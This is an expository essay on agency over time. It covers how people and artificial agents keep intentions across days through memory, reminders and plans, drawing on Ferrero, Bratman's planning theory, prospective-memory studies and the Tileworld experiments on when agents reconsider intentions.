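# Agency over time: how external records extend planning and recall

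## Why acting over time is hard for a limited agent

Agency over time, which philosophers call diachronic agency, is the capacity to pursue aims that take longer than a single act, such as building a house, finishing a degree, or doing on Thursday what one decided on Monday. People manage this with limited memory, attention and time to think, and they partly compensate for these limits with external records. An external record is information that an agent keeps outside its own memory for later use, such as a diary entry, a note, a reminder or a file. Philosophers ask what keeps a long pursuit coherent when nobody can attend to all of it at once. Psychologists have studied how people remember delayed intentions for more than three decades, but have only recently looked closely at how people use reminders to do so.

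A small example shows most of the difficulty. On Monday a person decides to post a form on Thursday if a second signature has arrived. Posting it will take two minutes, but she cannot do it on Monday because the signature is missing, and on Thursday she will be busy with something else. She has formed a future-directed intention (an intention to act at a later time), and it has to affect what she does three days after she stops thinking about it.

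### Acting only in the present

An agent can use its powers to act only at the present moment, a constraint that the philosopher Luca Ferrero calls temporal locality in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (2022). It can affect later events only indirectly, either by starting a chain of causes or by acting again at the later time. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to mail a letter on Thursday. Her decision achieves nothing unless she acts again on Thursday and drops the envelope in the box. After that, its delivery depends on causes outside her and requires no further act from her.

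Ferrero extends the point from doing to thinking. An agent can form, revise or give up a belief or an intention only in the present. On Monday the person can think about Thursday, and on Thursday she can think about Monday, but she can't do one day's thinking on another. So a decision can affect the future only through what it leaves behind, such as a change in her memory or habits, or marks on paper.

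A long project is therefore a series of present acts, and something that lasts has to connect them. The physical results of earlier work do part of this, since a builder who laid the foundations in March still has them in April. But the steps in building a house also have to fit one another, and someone who only responded to whatever was in front of her might end up with a heap of stones. Ferrero's chapter *Diachronic agency* (2022), from a handbook on the philosophy of agency, lists what an agent needs for its steps to fit. It needs fairly reliable expectations about the future, memories that save it from relearning at every moment where it is and what it can do, the ability to grasp the shape of a long activity as a whole, and desires and concerns stable enough to keep it going. Expectations and memories consist largely of information, which people can write down. It is much less clear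 whether writing can help keep concerns stable.

### Too little time, memory and attention

Temporal locality would constrain even an agent with an unlimited mind, but it would do such an agent little harm. Ferrero mentions imaginary agents who never run short of information or of the means to deliberate. On Thursday, one of them could work out instantly and effortlessly what to do about the form, so Monday's decision would hardly matter. Real people are in a different position because they face three shortages.

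Deliberation takes time that could go to other things. If the person had to decide again every morning whether to send the form, and whether to do it this week or next, she would make the same small decision four times by Thursday. If she were building a house, remaking every decision daily would leave her time for little else. On Michael Bratman's account of intention, settling a question closes it for later, and Ferrero describes the effect as a division of deliberative labour across time. This saves time only if what she decided on Monday is still available to her on Thursday. Otherwise she has to think the matter through again, and she may not remember that there is anything to decide.

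Intentions seem especially easy to forget. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on reminders, cites diary studies in which forgotten intentions, rather than forgotten facts or names, accounted for 50–70% of everyday memory failures. The true share may be lower, because the studies counted only lapses that people noticed. An unposted form tends to have consequences, whereas a forgotten fact can go unnoticed if nobody asks about it. Still, forgetting one step of a project can set back more than that step, because later steps often depend on it.

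Attention is a separate problem, because a person can have an intention stored in memory and not be thinking of it when the time comes to act. People pursue many goals at once, so they do not keep every intention in consciousness (Pupillo, Martinovic and colleagues, 2026, *The influence of negative affective states on the neurophysiological correlates*). They have to divide their attention between the current task and the signal to do something else, then interrupt the task. *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* gives the example of a student who means to hand in homework in the evening but spends the day in class, writing an essay and talking to friends, none of which concerns the homework. A project can stall in this way even though no one has forgotten it in the usual sense.

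Remembering and carrying out a plan can strain memory and attention even over a few seconds. In an online task that Gilbert and colleagues describe, participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but they may be told at the start to make exceptions, such as dragging number 3 to the top. Participants who had to rely on memory alone did worse when they had three exceptions to remember rather than one, and when a pop-up arithmetic problem interrupted them.

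### Remembering the past and remembering to act

Psychologists distinguish two abilities that people usually call "memory". Retrospective memory is memory of past events and learned facts. Prospective memory is remembering to do what one intended when the right time or event comes. An intention's cue is the time, event or signal at which a person should act on it. The cue for the form is awkward because it combines a time, Thursday, with an event, the signature's arrival. She needs both, so if the signature comes on Tuesday she should still wait.

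Remembering to act involves some remembering of the past, because the person must recall what she meant to do. *Sleep Improves Prospective Remembering by Facilitating Spontaneous-Associative Retrieval Processes* separates remembering *that* something has to be done from remembering *what* it is. Either can fail without the other. On Thursday she may sense that she has something left to do but not remember what it is, or she may be able to say what she decided on Monday if asked, but still forget to post the form.

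Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, measured both kinds of memory in 152 university students. They told the students to send an email 48 hours later, at 7 p.m., and then showed them a three-minute news video. Of the students who had set a reminder, 84% sent the email within 15 minutes of 7 p.m., compared with 37% of those relying on memory alone. A surprise questionnaire then tested what everyone recalled of the video. The groups did not differ reliably, each recalling on average between 8 and 11 details out of a possible 171. So a reminder can help people act on time without changing how much they recall. The video was unrelated to the email, though, and the experiment doesn't show why some students missed the time. They may have forgotten the instruction, or they may have remembered it but been busy with something else.

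To tell such failures apart, researchers commonly use a scheme from Kliegel and colleagues that divides prospective remembering into four phases. In the case of the form they run as follows:

1. Forming the intention: on Monday she settles what to do, when, and on what condition.
2. Retaining it: the intention stays in memory through Tuesday and Wednesday while she does other things.
3. Initiating it: on Thursday she notices that the moment has come and turns from what she is doing.
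4. Executing it: she posts the form, and posts it as she had planned.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Impairment in the Intention Formation and Execution Phases of Prospective Memory*, tested the phases separately in 31 people with Parkinson's disease and 27 healthy people, both groups in their late sixties on average. Each participant planned how to spend six minutes on six small tasks under a set of scoring rules. After a delay filled with other tests, the participant filled in a questionnaire and had to start on the plan, unprompted, straight after answering a question about date of birth. Of the 27 healthy participants, 24 could recall their plan during the delay, but only 14 started it at the right point. The examiner prompted anyone who missed the cue, and 25 of the 27 carried out the tasks exactly as they had planned.

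These healthy participants were weakest at initiation. The sample is small, and the recall check came before one more test and a five-minute rest, so some of them could have forgotten the plan afterwards. This is unlikely, because nearly all of them followed the plan once they had started. The participants with Parkinson's disease differed from the healthy group most clearly in the first phase. Their plans scored about 8 points for sophistication, compared with nearly 14 for the healthy group, but the two groups did not differ reliably in how often they retained the plan or started it on time.

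An agent can also start too early, or act twice. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, study software agents built on large language models (programs that generate text and, in these agents, also act for a user). In their example, a user asks the agent to share some slides after approval. A later discussion of revisions may bring the request to mind, but sharing the slides then would be premature. When the approval notice arrives, the agent should share them without being reminded, and it should not share them again because of the same request. People also repeat completed actions. Bei and colleagues cite research on human memory in which intentions that people had already carried out came back and led them to repeat the act. *An investigation into prospective memory in children with developmental dyslexia* accounts for this by merging initiation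 and execution into one phase and adding a last phase, remembering that the task has been done.

### Records that preserve and records that prompt

People rely on things outside their heads for a good deal of this work. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. It includes more than using records, since tilting one's head to look at a crooked picture also counts. Intention offloading is the narrower practice of leaving a reminder in the world instead of holding an intention in mind. Gilbert and colleagues list diaries, calendars, sticky notes, phone alerts, other people, and objects in strategic places. A form propped against the front door is a borderline external record, because only its position serves as a reminder to post it.

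Richmond et al. (2024), in *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading*, compare two familiar habits, noting appointments in a calendar and taking notes during a meeting. Both produce written records, but people use them differently. Someone who goes back to meeting notes already has a question, so the notes can sit in a drawer for a year, provided they are legible and full enough to answer questions the writer did not foresee. A record meant to prompt an act, such as a calendar entry, has to reach someone who is thinking about something else and not looking for it. Where it is, or when it makes a noise, matters more than how much it contains.

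Many records are good at either prompting an action or preserving a decision, but bad at the other. An alarm at noon on Thursday with no text prompts her but doesn't record what it is for, so she has to remember that herself. A line in a desk diary preserves Monday's decision exactly, but it prompts her only if she opens the diary on Thursday, which she also has to remember unless she does it out of habit. Of the four phases, the diary line mainly helps with retaining the intention, and the alarm mainly helps with initiating it.

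### What has to last from Monday to Thursday

Suppose someone writes herself a note on Monday to send a form on Thursday. For her to send it as she intended, five things have to last until then: the action, the condition for taking it, her reason, her commitment to doing it, and the knowledge of whether she has already done it.

A note can record the action, "Post the form", and the address. It can also record the condition, "Thursday, if the second signature is in", but when she writes the note on Monday she can't know whether the signature will be in, so she has to check on Thursday. This also means she can't arrange the whole task in advance and forget about it. A third group of Silva and colleagues' students could, because their email depended only on the time. They scheduled it to go out automatically, and 92% of those emails went out on time.

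A written note can also record the reason for a task, but someone writing in a hurry will leave it out, which may matter later. Suppose a note says only "post the form", and on Wednesday the office starts accepting forms online. The reader cannot tell whether she still needs to post it. If the note also said "so that it reaches them by Friday", she could work it out.

Knowing whether she has posted the form is harder, because she hasn't posted it yet when she writes the note on Monday. She has to tick the note after she comes back from the postbox, and a missing tick could mean either that she did not post the form or that she posted it and forgot to tick. Checking whether the form is still on her desk would be safer. Even a tick records only that she did her part. Bei and colleagues make the same distinction for their software agents, where issuing an action does not verify that the user's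 goal has been met.

The remaining question is whether a note can preserve her commitment. She can write "I have decided to post this", and on Thursday she can read the sentence and believe it. But if Ferrero is right about temporal locality, the agent at the present time always determines whether to go on supporting a plan from her past. People usually don't notice this because they carry on with their plans by default. It becomes visible when she has forgotten the decision and only the note remains. She might then take up the plan as her own, or treat the note as she would a colleague's, as evidence that someone once thought this a good idea. After reading the same words, she may be committed again or may only know that she was committed on Monday.

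## What intentions do for an agent with limited time to think

A woman can read on Thursday, in her own handwriting, that she decided to post a form, and still not be committed to posting it. Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention is largely an account of what such a commitment involves. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats intentions as parts of usually incomplete plans and describes an intention by its effects on what a person goes on to think and do.

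Before Bratman, philosophers more often started from action. If someone raised her arm to signal for a cab, they explained this by her desire for a cab and her belief that raising her arm would get one, without mentioning a separate state of intending. Bratman starts from intentions to act later. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he points out that a person may intend to start her car now or intend to start it later today. In the second case, she has not yet acted, so there is no action to explain by her desires. A philosopher who rejects a separate state of intending has to say that she merely has some combination of desires and beliefs about the car, and Bratman thinks this leaves out her commitment to starting it.

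Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for deciding in advance. Deciding early reduces the deliberation needed on a busy day. People also need to coordinate their own activities and to coordinate with others, and they can do this only if they can count on some things being settled.

### What an intention adds to a desire

Bratman's main example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he has formed it, he stops weighing whether to go on Sunday, and his wife can plan to meet him. He then has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take a limousine in the afternoon, but he rules it out because he already plans to see an old friend then. A cab or a bus after the visit would fit his plans, so he weighs speed and convenience against cost for only those two. If he settles on a cab at 6 p.m. and sees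 that it is 6 p.m., he will normally at least try to take one.

A desire to be home on Sunday would do much less than an intention to be there. Bratman (2016) observes that people often want things they cannot have together, or want an end without wanting the means to it. Someone can want to spend the same evening in two cities without making any mistake. If he *intended* to spend it in both, he would have to give up one of the intentions, because they could not both succeed. Bratman calls this a demand for consistency. He adds a demand for means-end coherence: a person must settle on the means to what he intends by the time he believes he has to.

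Intentions also differ from predictions. The traveller may believe he will be tired on Sunday, but this belief doesn't lead him to look for ways to become tired. The two are still connected, since he can't rationally intend to catch the flight while believing he can't catch it.

Some philosophers reply that an intention might still be a combination of beliefs and desires. Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that this matters little to someone designing an agent, because intentions would function differently from other desires whatever they consisted of. The same seems true of the person with the form. She needs something that settles the question on Monday and affects her on Thursday, and an intention can do both whether or not it is a kind of desire.

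### Why plans are partial

Someone who decides on Monday to post a form has probably not decided which postbox to use. Bratman, Israel and Pollack argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) that a sensible agent leaves gaps like this on purpose. Agents have limited knowledge as well as limited time to think, and much of the detail in a plan for the distant future would be wasted when circumstances changed.

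A plan can have gaps in time. In one of their examples, a woman has planned a lecture, a stop at a bookshop to buy a book, a meeting and collecting her child from school, but has not decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. A plan can also leave the means open, as when she has decided to buy the book but not which route to take or which credit card to use. Leaving the means open keeps more plans compatible with one another. If she plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can't also plan to pay cash for the book, but she can still plan to buy it.

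An agent can leave parts of a plan undecided only until further delay would endanger the plan. In the meantime, she has to keep track of which parts she has settled, or she will either repeat old decisions or assume she made ones she never did.

### How a filter saves deliberation

Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). They were responding to two research traditions that had largely ignored the time thinking takes. Decision theorists described an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value, as if it could work this out at every instant. Most AI planning programs built a complete plan as if the world would not change in the meantime. A real agent's situation may change before it finishes deliberating.

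Their agent stores its beliefs, its desires, its current plans and a library of recipes for getting things done. A new option goes through these steps:

1. *Proposal.* One process, the means-end reasoner, suggests ways to fill the gaps in current plans. Another, the opportunity analyser, suggests options when the agent perceives a change in its surroundings, including ways to avoid a new threat.
2. *Compatibility filter.* The agent checks the option against its current plans. A compatible option goes on to deliberation.
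3. *Filter override.* In parallel, the agent checks whether the option meets any of a set of conditions that mark it as important. An incompatible option that meets one of them also goes to deliberation, and the intention it clashes with comes up for reconsideration. The agent drops any other incompatible option without further thought.
4. *Deliberation.* The agent weighs the remaining options by its beliefs and desires and forms an intention. This becomes part of its plans, so it affects what the filter blocks next time.

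The filter saves time only if it is much faster than deliberation, so the designers accept a crude one. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, so it would sometimes let through an option that clashes with the agent's plans or block one that doesn't.

Their example is Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie must fix a dead video display. Picture tubes often burn out, so it plans to replace the tube and brings a new one. On arrival it finds that someone has turned the contrast all the way down. The opportunity analyser proposes turning it up. This option is incompatible with the plan to fix the display by replacing the tube, so it fails the filter. But tubes are expensive, and if Rosie's override lets through cheaper alternatives to replacing one, the option still reaches deliberation, where it easily wins. Rosie then drops the intention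 to replace the tube and forms one to adjust the contrast, without reconsidering whether to fix the display.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an option incompatible with its plans triggers the override, and bold when it does not. They use the example of Rosie to show that either response can be right or wrong, depending on how much time thinking takes and what it would change.

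| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result of deliberating, or what it would have been | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast turned down | Yes | Changes to a much cheaper repair | Yes |
| Old tube is repairable | Yes | Changes to a slightly better repair, after a long comparison | No |
| Old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Keeps the original plan | No |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Would have kept the original plan | Yes |
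| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | Would have changed, at little cost | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would displace important work | No | Would have changed, at too high a cost | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses the slightly worse of two tubes without comparing them. The designers consider this acceptable because the comparison would have taken more effort than the improvement was worth. They also doubt that anyone could build an override that always got these cases right. If it sent an option to deliberation only when the agent would make a worthwhile change, the agent could skip deliberation and adopt the option immediately. With any realistic override, reducing wasted deliberation also means missing more improvements. The best compromise depends on the agent's surroundings, but Bratman and colleagues did not try to measure how.

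### The Tileworld experiments

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world to measure this. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles, pushing tiles into holes for points. Holes appear and disappear while it works, so it must keep choosing between the hole it is heading for and a new one. The experimenter sets how fast the world changes and how readily the agent reconsiders.

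As Cariani describes their agent, the override compares only points. It triggers when the new hole is worth more than the current one by some margin $v$. Deliberation can use a fuller estimate of what a hole is worth. For an agent $a$ and a hole $h$ that needs $n$ tiles $t_1, \dots, t_n$, this is

$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

Suppose the agent is heading for a 12-point hole 4 steps away, which needs one tile that lies 1 step from the hole. The value of this option is 12 / (4 + 2 × 1) = 2. A 20-point hole then appears 10 steps away, with its nearest tile 5 steps from it, so its value is 20 / (10 + 2 × 5) = 1. If the override margin is 5 points, the new hole triggers deliberation because it scores 8 points more, but the agent then continues toward the first hole, which has the higher value. If the margin is 10 points, the agent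 ignores the new hole and saves the time it would have spent deliberating.

Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simplified Tileworld and replaced the override with a fixed schedule for reconsidering intentions. The cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, the bold agent only after completing its current intention, and other agents at intervals in between. "Bold" here describes the agent's schedule, whereas for Rosie it described a response to a particular option. Cariani would prefer "stubborn" for this new sense. According to Cariani's summary, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reopening decisions, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

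In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack returned to the original kind of filter in a richer Tileworld. The first version had given agents too little to deliberate about, so the new one added fuel to maintain, stockpiles to build and extra points for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, and an agent took one tick to move one step. The least committed agent always stopped to consider a change it noticed, while the most committed seldom did so before finishing its plan. Pollack scored the agents on effectiveness, a normalised measure of the points they earned.

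The most committed agent was reliably more effective than the least committed at nine of the eleven rates of change. The *t* statistic, which measures a difference against the variation between trials, rose from 1.1 in the slowest world to 7.0 at a moderate rate and fell to 0.7 in the fastest. The advantage was modest. Pollack plots it on an axis that ends at 0.11, while effectiveness reached about 0.65. Beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed brought no further gain.

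Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects that both grow with the rate of change. In a slow world, few new options arrive and there is usually time to consider them, so filtering has little benefit. In a faster world, the agent has less time to respond, so the benefit grows. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so missing a good opportunity does more harm. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything and their scores barely differed.

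Pollack presents these results as replicating and extending Kinny and Georgeff's, but the two sets of results seem to disagree about worlds that change quickly. Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did better than their committed ones in such worlds, whereas in Pollack's experiment the advantage of commitment shrank but never became a disadvantage. Pollack may not have tested worlds that change fast enough. The agents also differed, since Pollack's used a filter with an override, which can let in an especially good option halfway through a plan, unlike an agent that never reconsiders until it has finished.

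Both sets of results depend on deliberation taking time. Pollack and Ringuette noted that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is very simple. The experiments measure what an agent gains by sticking to an intention it still has. They leave out the problem the woman with the form has, because a Tileworld agent doesn't forget which hole it was heading for.

A points margin would be little use outside Tileworld. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider when a new option is much better in some respect that the agent can judge with little or no effort, with a separate threshold for each respect. A Tileworld agent might have one threshold for points and another for distance. He argues that a single threshold for overall desirability would save almost no deliberation, because working out whether an option is sufficiently more desirable overall is most of what deliberation does. Cariani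 has not tested his proposal in simulations, but he calls for someone to do so.

### When it is reasonable to reconsider

A person can't set her own thresholds as a programmer can, and she may want to know whether she was right to stick to a particular plan. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement of what is best given what one now believes. He saw no general reason to go on as intended if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this gives intentions too little stability. For him, whether she was right to stick to the plan depends on what she has learned since she decided.

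An agent has to reconsider an intention if she comes to believe that she can't carry it out, but normally needn't if she only learns of another reason in favour of it. Other cases are harder. Suppose she has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and on arriving finds that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can afford them. Or suppose she learns on the way that a string quartet is also playing. Bratman calls such news a *prima facie* trigger, meaning that it gives her some reason to reconsider, but perhaps not enough.

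Reconsidering is then worthwhile only if it would change her mind and the improvement would outweigh the effort. That effort includes a few minutes' thought outside the theatre and, usually, reworking other plans she has adjusted to fit this one, such as meeting a friend there or a table booked nearby. So she can be right to see the play even though she would have chosen the quartet if she had been deciding from scratch.

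She will rarely ask herself either question, since working out whether to reconsider would use up much of the time she is trying to save. Mostly she relies on habits of noticing some kinds of news and ignoring others. Bratman therefore assesses these habits by how well they serve her over the long run. If a habit serves her well enough, she is reasonable to stick to her plan when the habit leads her to, even on an occasion when reconsidering would have been better. He doesn't say how well a habit must serve her, so his account gives her a way to compare habits more than a rule to follow.

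The long-run benefits of seldom reconsidering intentions include being easier to rely on. If a friend knows that an agent seldom reconsiders a lunch appointment, he will go further out of his way to keep it. She can also rely on herself. When she starts a book, she can justify the early sacrifices more easily if she knows that she won't reconsider the whole project at every setback.

Bratman, in *Planning Theory of Acting Together*, also describes a pressure against reconsidering an intention when an agent has no relevant new information. This pressure matters most on dull days in the middle of a project, when she just feels less like working. People can also abandon a plan without ever reconsidering it. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's account of stability needs an additional norm, which he calls plasticity, mainly to cover such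 cases.

### The objection that stability becomes stubbornness

If good habits can make it reasonable to carry out a plan that reconsideration would have overturned, the theory might seem to recommend sticking to bad plans. Bratman takes this objection from J. J. C. Smart's criticism of rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever rules have the best consequences. Suppose someone keeps promises because she accepts that rule for its good consequences, but sees that breaking a promise she made to a dying person on a desert island would now do the most good. Smart called it superstitious "rule-worship" to keep the promise anyway, since consequences were her only reason for having the rule. By the same reasoning, someone who keeps to a plan because her habit of doing so usually has good results, while seeing that this time it does not, would be guilty of habit worship.

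Bratman replies by limiting what the habits cover. If it is obvious to an agent that she would do better to reconsider, even allowing for the time and effort of reconsidering, she must reconsider, just as she would have to if the plan had become impossible. His one exception is for someone with a special reason to distrust her own judgement at the time, such as being exhausted or having decided beforehand that she reasons badly when tempted.

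This answers Smart's version of the charge, because an agent never has to follow a habit that she clearly sees is leading her wrong. She may still go ahead with a bad plan when a good habit keeps her from noticing that it is bad. Bratman accepts this as a drawback of having habits at all. An agent who never made this mistake would have to examine every piece of news, and she formed intentions to avoid doing that.

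Edward McClennen argued that Bratman's own reasoning supports more stability in intentions than Bratman allows. He used a version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill but not kill her. A machine tests whether she has the intention and can act on it, and if so, the money reaches her account in the morning. By the afternoon she has nothing to gain by drinking, but if she is the sort of person who would therefore refuse, the machine will detect this and she will get nothing. McClennen concludes that she should adopt a policy of sticking to such plans, and drink. Bratman replies that by the afternoon it will be obvious to her that she would do better not to drink, so his limit on stability applies and she should refuse, although this means she will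 not get the money.

Bratman allows that the answer may be different for someone designing a machine. The designer can build in whichever policy of reconsideration works best over the long run, even if it sometimes makes the machine carry out a plan that it would be better to drop. No one then has to defend both the policy and the particular act, which was the awkward position of Smart's promise-keeper. Bratman offers this only as a conjecture, and it seems to hold only while the designer does all the justifying. If the machine looked for reasons for both its policies and its individual acts, it would be what he calls a reflective agent and would face the same problem as a person.

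## Whether an agent must be able to keep an intention

Bratman's theory explains what intentions do for an agent who has them, but it leaves open how much an agent could do without them. It is easy to confuse three claims about this:

1. Any action requires a goal that lasts as long as the action does.
2. A long project requires something that keeps its steps together.
3. That something must be a future-directed intention, formed early and kept until the time to act.

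Posting the form takes the woman two minutes, and she needs to keep the aim for that long. If she lost it halfway to the postbox, she would be left in the street holding an envelope. But that doesn't mean she must have kept the aim since Monday. If she had forgotten about the form, found it on Thursday with both signatures, and seen that it should be posted, she would post it just as successfully.

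*Diachronic Structural Rationality* (Ferrero 2014) gives a more general reason why an agent must last at least briefly. An agent who existed only for an instant could hold contradictory beliefs, but nobody could expect her to correct them, because correcting them takes time. Any agent who can respond to reasons must therefore persist, along with a core of her attitudes, for at least as long as one correction takes. This requires very little memory. Ferrero describes a subject who cannot retain evidence but at every moment believes exactly what she judges her present evidence to support. She might be perfectly rational, although her beliefs would stay the same only if she kept encountering the same evidence.

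### Agents that last and agents that plan

Ferrero starts from agents much simpler than people to see what longer pursuits require. His pure momentary agent exists only long enough to perform one basic action and cares only about what is going on at that moment. He then extends this agent in two ways, by letting it live longer and by letting it think about later times.

A simple continuous agent lives longer but still cares only about the present. Ferrero's example is a pigeon that wants the seeds next to it and keeps pecking as long as there are more nearby. An observer can correctly say that it has been foraging for an hour, though the pigeon has no concept of doing so. The pigeon still benefits from foraging for that long, because it does not use up all the food at once. Such agents can do more than repeat the same act, since one act can change their surroundings or habits in a way that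 prepares for a different one. Ferrero conjectures that most, and perhaps all, non-human organisms are agents of this kind.

The opposite case is an agent that exists for only a moment but can predict and care about what its act will lead to. It can plan in a minimal sense, by picturing a sequence of later steps and choosing an act that will set them off. Ferrero calls such plans "ballistic", because the agent can't steer the sequence once it has begun. People sometimes plan like this too, as when engineers send a rover to Mars and cannot directly control its landing. Later momentary agents might find the plan and follow it, but they might also ignore it, or do what it requires for unrelated reasons.

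The pigeon's pecking adds up to a good meal because of where the seeds lie and because natural selection has favoured pecking, not because the pigeon is aiming for a good meal. The momentary planner knows what the steps are for but depends on others to take them. Ferrero concludes that an agent must both persist and act on a conception of the whole, so that whoever understands the plan is still there to guide it.

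Even then, she may come to reject what she once stood for. Ferrero argues that she isn't obliged to keep the old plan just because she is the same agent who made it, in either of two senses of "same agent". In the weaker sense, she is continuous with the woman who made the plan, but people can change enormously while remaining continuous. In the stronger sense, she is one agent over time if her past and present selves act from a shared set of commitments. But this is true of her only if she accepts those commitments now, so it can't be her reason for accepting them.

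He illustrates this with Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who embraces socialism and expects to lose his ideals as he ages. The law may hold the old man liable for debts from his youth, but he can regard his youthful projects as someone else's. Ferrero adds a version in which the change is gradual. In middle age the nobleman still supports some of his early projects and has dropped others, though as a young man he thought all of them were inseparable.

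Galen Strawson suggests that people might be better off without this kind of unity. On Ferrero's account of his view, a person can live an "episodic" life, as a succession of selves who do not identify with one another, and organising a whole life around a single story may do more harm than good. Ferrero agrees that people have some choice about how unified their lives are but doubts, without giving an argument, that closer integration tends to be harmful. An episodic person could still finish long projects. She could post the form on Thursday by cooperating with her Monday self as she would with a colleague.

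### What holds a long project together

Some long undertakings need very little guidance to reach their end. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, gives several examples. Someone lights a fuse, and an explosion follows without any further act. An agent that, like a bacterium, always moves towards the higher concentration of glucose nearby ends up at the source without aiming for it. A driver who has compared two highways to the same city and chosen one then needs only to stay in her lane and follow the traffic.

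It is harder to build a stone arch this way. The arch may collapse if the mason stops before placing the keystone, whereas a pigeon that stops early has only eaten fewer seeds. The mason has to choose each step for its place in the whole structure. Ferrero calls an activity internally unified if it has this kind of structure and the agent carries it through because he continues to see the point of it. The agent must also expect to keep seeing the point, and must not have to trick or bribe himself into finishing. Ferrero argues that only an agent capable of future-directed intentions can engage in such activities, and that making them possible is the main benefit of these intentions, ahead of any time they save.

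The arch example is good evidence that a long project needs something to keep its steps together, but weaker evidence that only a future-directed intention can do this, because Ferrero's definition of an internally unified activity already includes the agent's continuing approval of the whole. A mason who put every stone where a foreman pointed, without ever thinking about the arch, would still build an arch that stood, though his activity would not meet the definition. Ferrero would say that its unity came from outside the mason. That seems right, but then the foreman might be the only one who needed an intention about the arch.

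In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* (Ferrero, 2012), Ferrero describes agents who would not need to store their intentions. These "frictionless deliberators" are imaginary agents who have full information and can deliberate instantly, but they would still have to build a house in stages. He argues that one rational constraint applies to them. If such an agent intends at any point to carry out an activity that runs from time 1 to time 10, she must believe that she will continue to approve of it until time 10, as long as she remains able to do it. She need not remember having intended to build the house, as long as the case for building it stays the same.

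This might seem to fail when two options, such as brick and timber, are equally good, because she could choose brick on Monday and timber on Tuesday. Once she had begun building, the work already done would often break the tie, since foundations dug for brick make brick the better choice. Bratman calls this a "snowball effect". Before she began, switching would not harm her, because deliberation takes her no time or effort, though it might inconvenience a builder's merchant who had to keep changing her order.

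Ferrero describes an ordinary person's retained intention as a summary that stands in for deliberation she may no longer remember. He proposes that someone who still has such an intention should keep it if she believes that her time and information are scarce, that she has remembered the intention correctly, and that the grounds for it still hold. She usually judges the grounds indirectly, by asking whether she is in a better position to decide now than when she formed the intention. If she has forgotten the intention, this constraint does not require her to adopt it again. Ferrero regards forgetting as a failure of the memory that her reasoning depends on, not an error in the reasoning.

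The claim that agents need stored intentions is much easier to defend for agents with limited time and information than for agents in general. But even a limited agent might manage by storing something else, such as only the information that she had once decided.

### Whether a past decision has to bind

Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, discuss a person who decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch and orders one at noon. Some philosophers find this puzzling. If she simply does what she decided in the morning, her earlier self seems to be telling her what to do, but if she reopens the question at noon, the morning's decision has settled nothing.

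David Velleman proposes that a decision gives the later self a reason to carry it out, so she follows it of her own accord. Sarah Paul suggests a more specific reason. Each time someone breaks a decision, she gets evidence that her decisions do not determine what she will do, and this weakens an ability she needs to resist temptation and cooperate with others. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that, on Paul's account, someone who chose a burrito because it would be delicious would end up eating it partly to protect this ability. They also doubt that giving someone a new reason always leaves her free, because a robber who demands her money or her life also gives her a reason.

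They make a similar objection to the idea that rationality requires people to follow through. Suppose I scatter my dirty laundry around your house on the day you plan to clean it thoroughly, and block the exits so that you can't get rid of the laundry. You must now either wash my clothes or give up your plan, so I have used a requirement of rationality to manipulate you. Ferrero's own solution avoids this objection. He thinks that, under certain conditions, an earlier decision gives someone a reason not to reopen the question, because she delegated it to an earlier time when she could deliberate at least as well. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that this makes following a decision too much like taking an expert's advice. The account also fits a decision about lunch badly, since she probably knows better at noon what she would like to eat.

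Nefsky and Tenenbaum's own answer is that the person at noon is the same agent who decided at breakfast, so she is acting on her own decision and there is no problem to solve. If someone decides to call her grandmother after finishing a paragraph, the intention may simply persist and move her to pick up the phone. She needs no extra reason to do what she decided. They leave open whether decisions might give people reasons on other grounds. On their account, past decisions don't have to bind her, but she still has to keep the intention until she finishes the paragraph.

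Tenenbaum's *Minimalism about Intention* argues that the theory of rationality should give intentions a far smaller role and return the main role to actions. A long action can have gaps. A woman building a house is still building it while she sleeps, so what carries over to the next morning might be the unfinished action rather than a separate state of intending. This explanation is less natural for a woman who has decided to post a form but has done nothing about it yet, unless deciding to post it already counts as a start.

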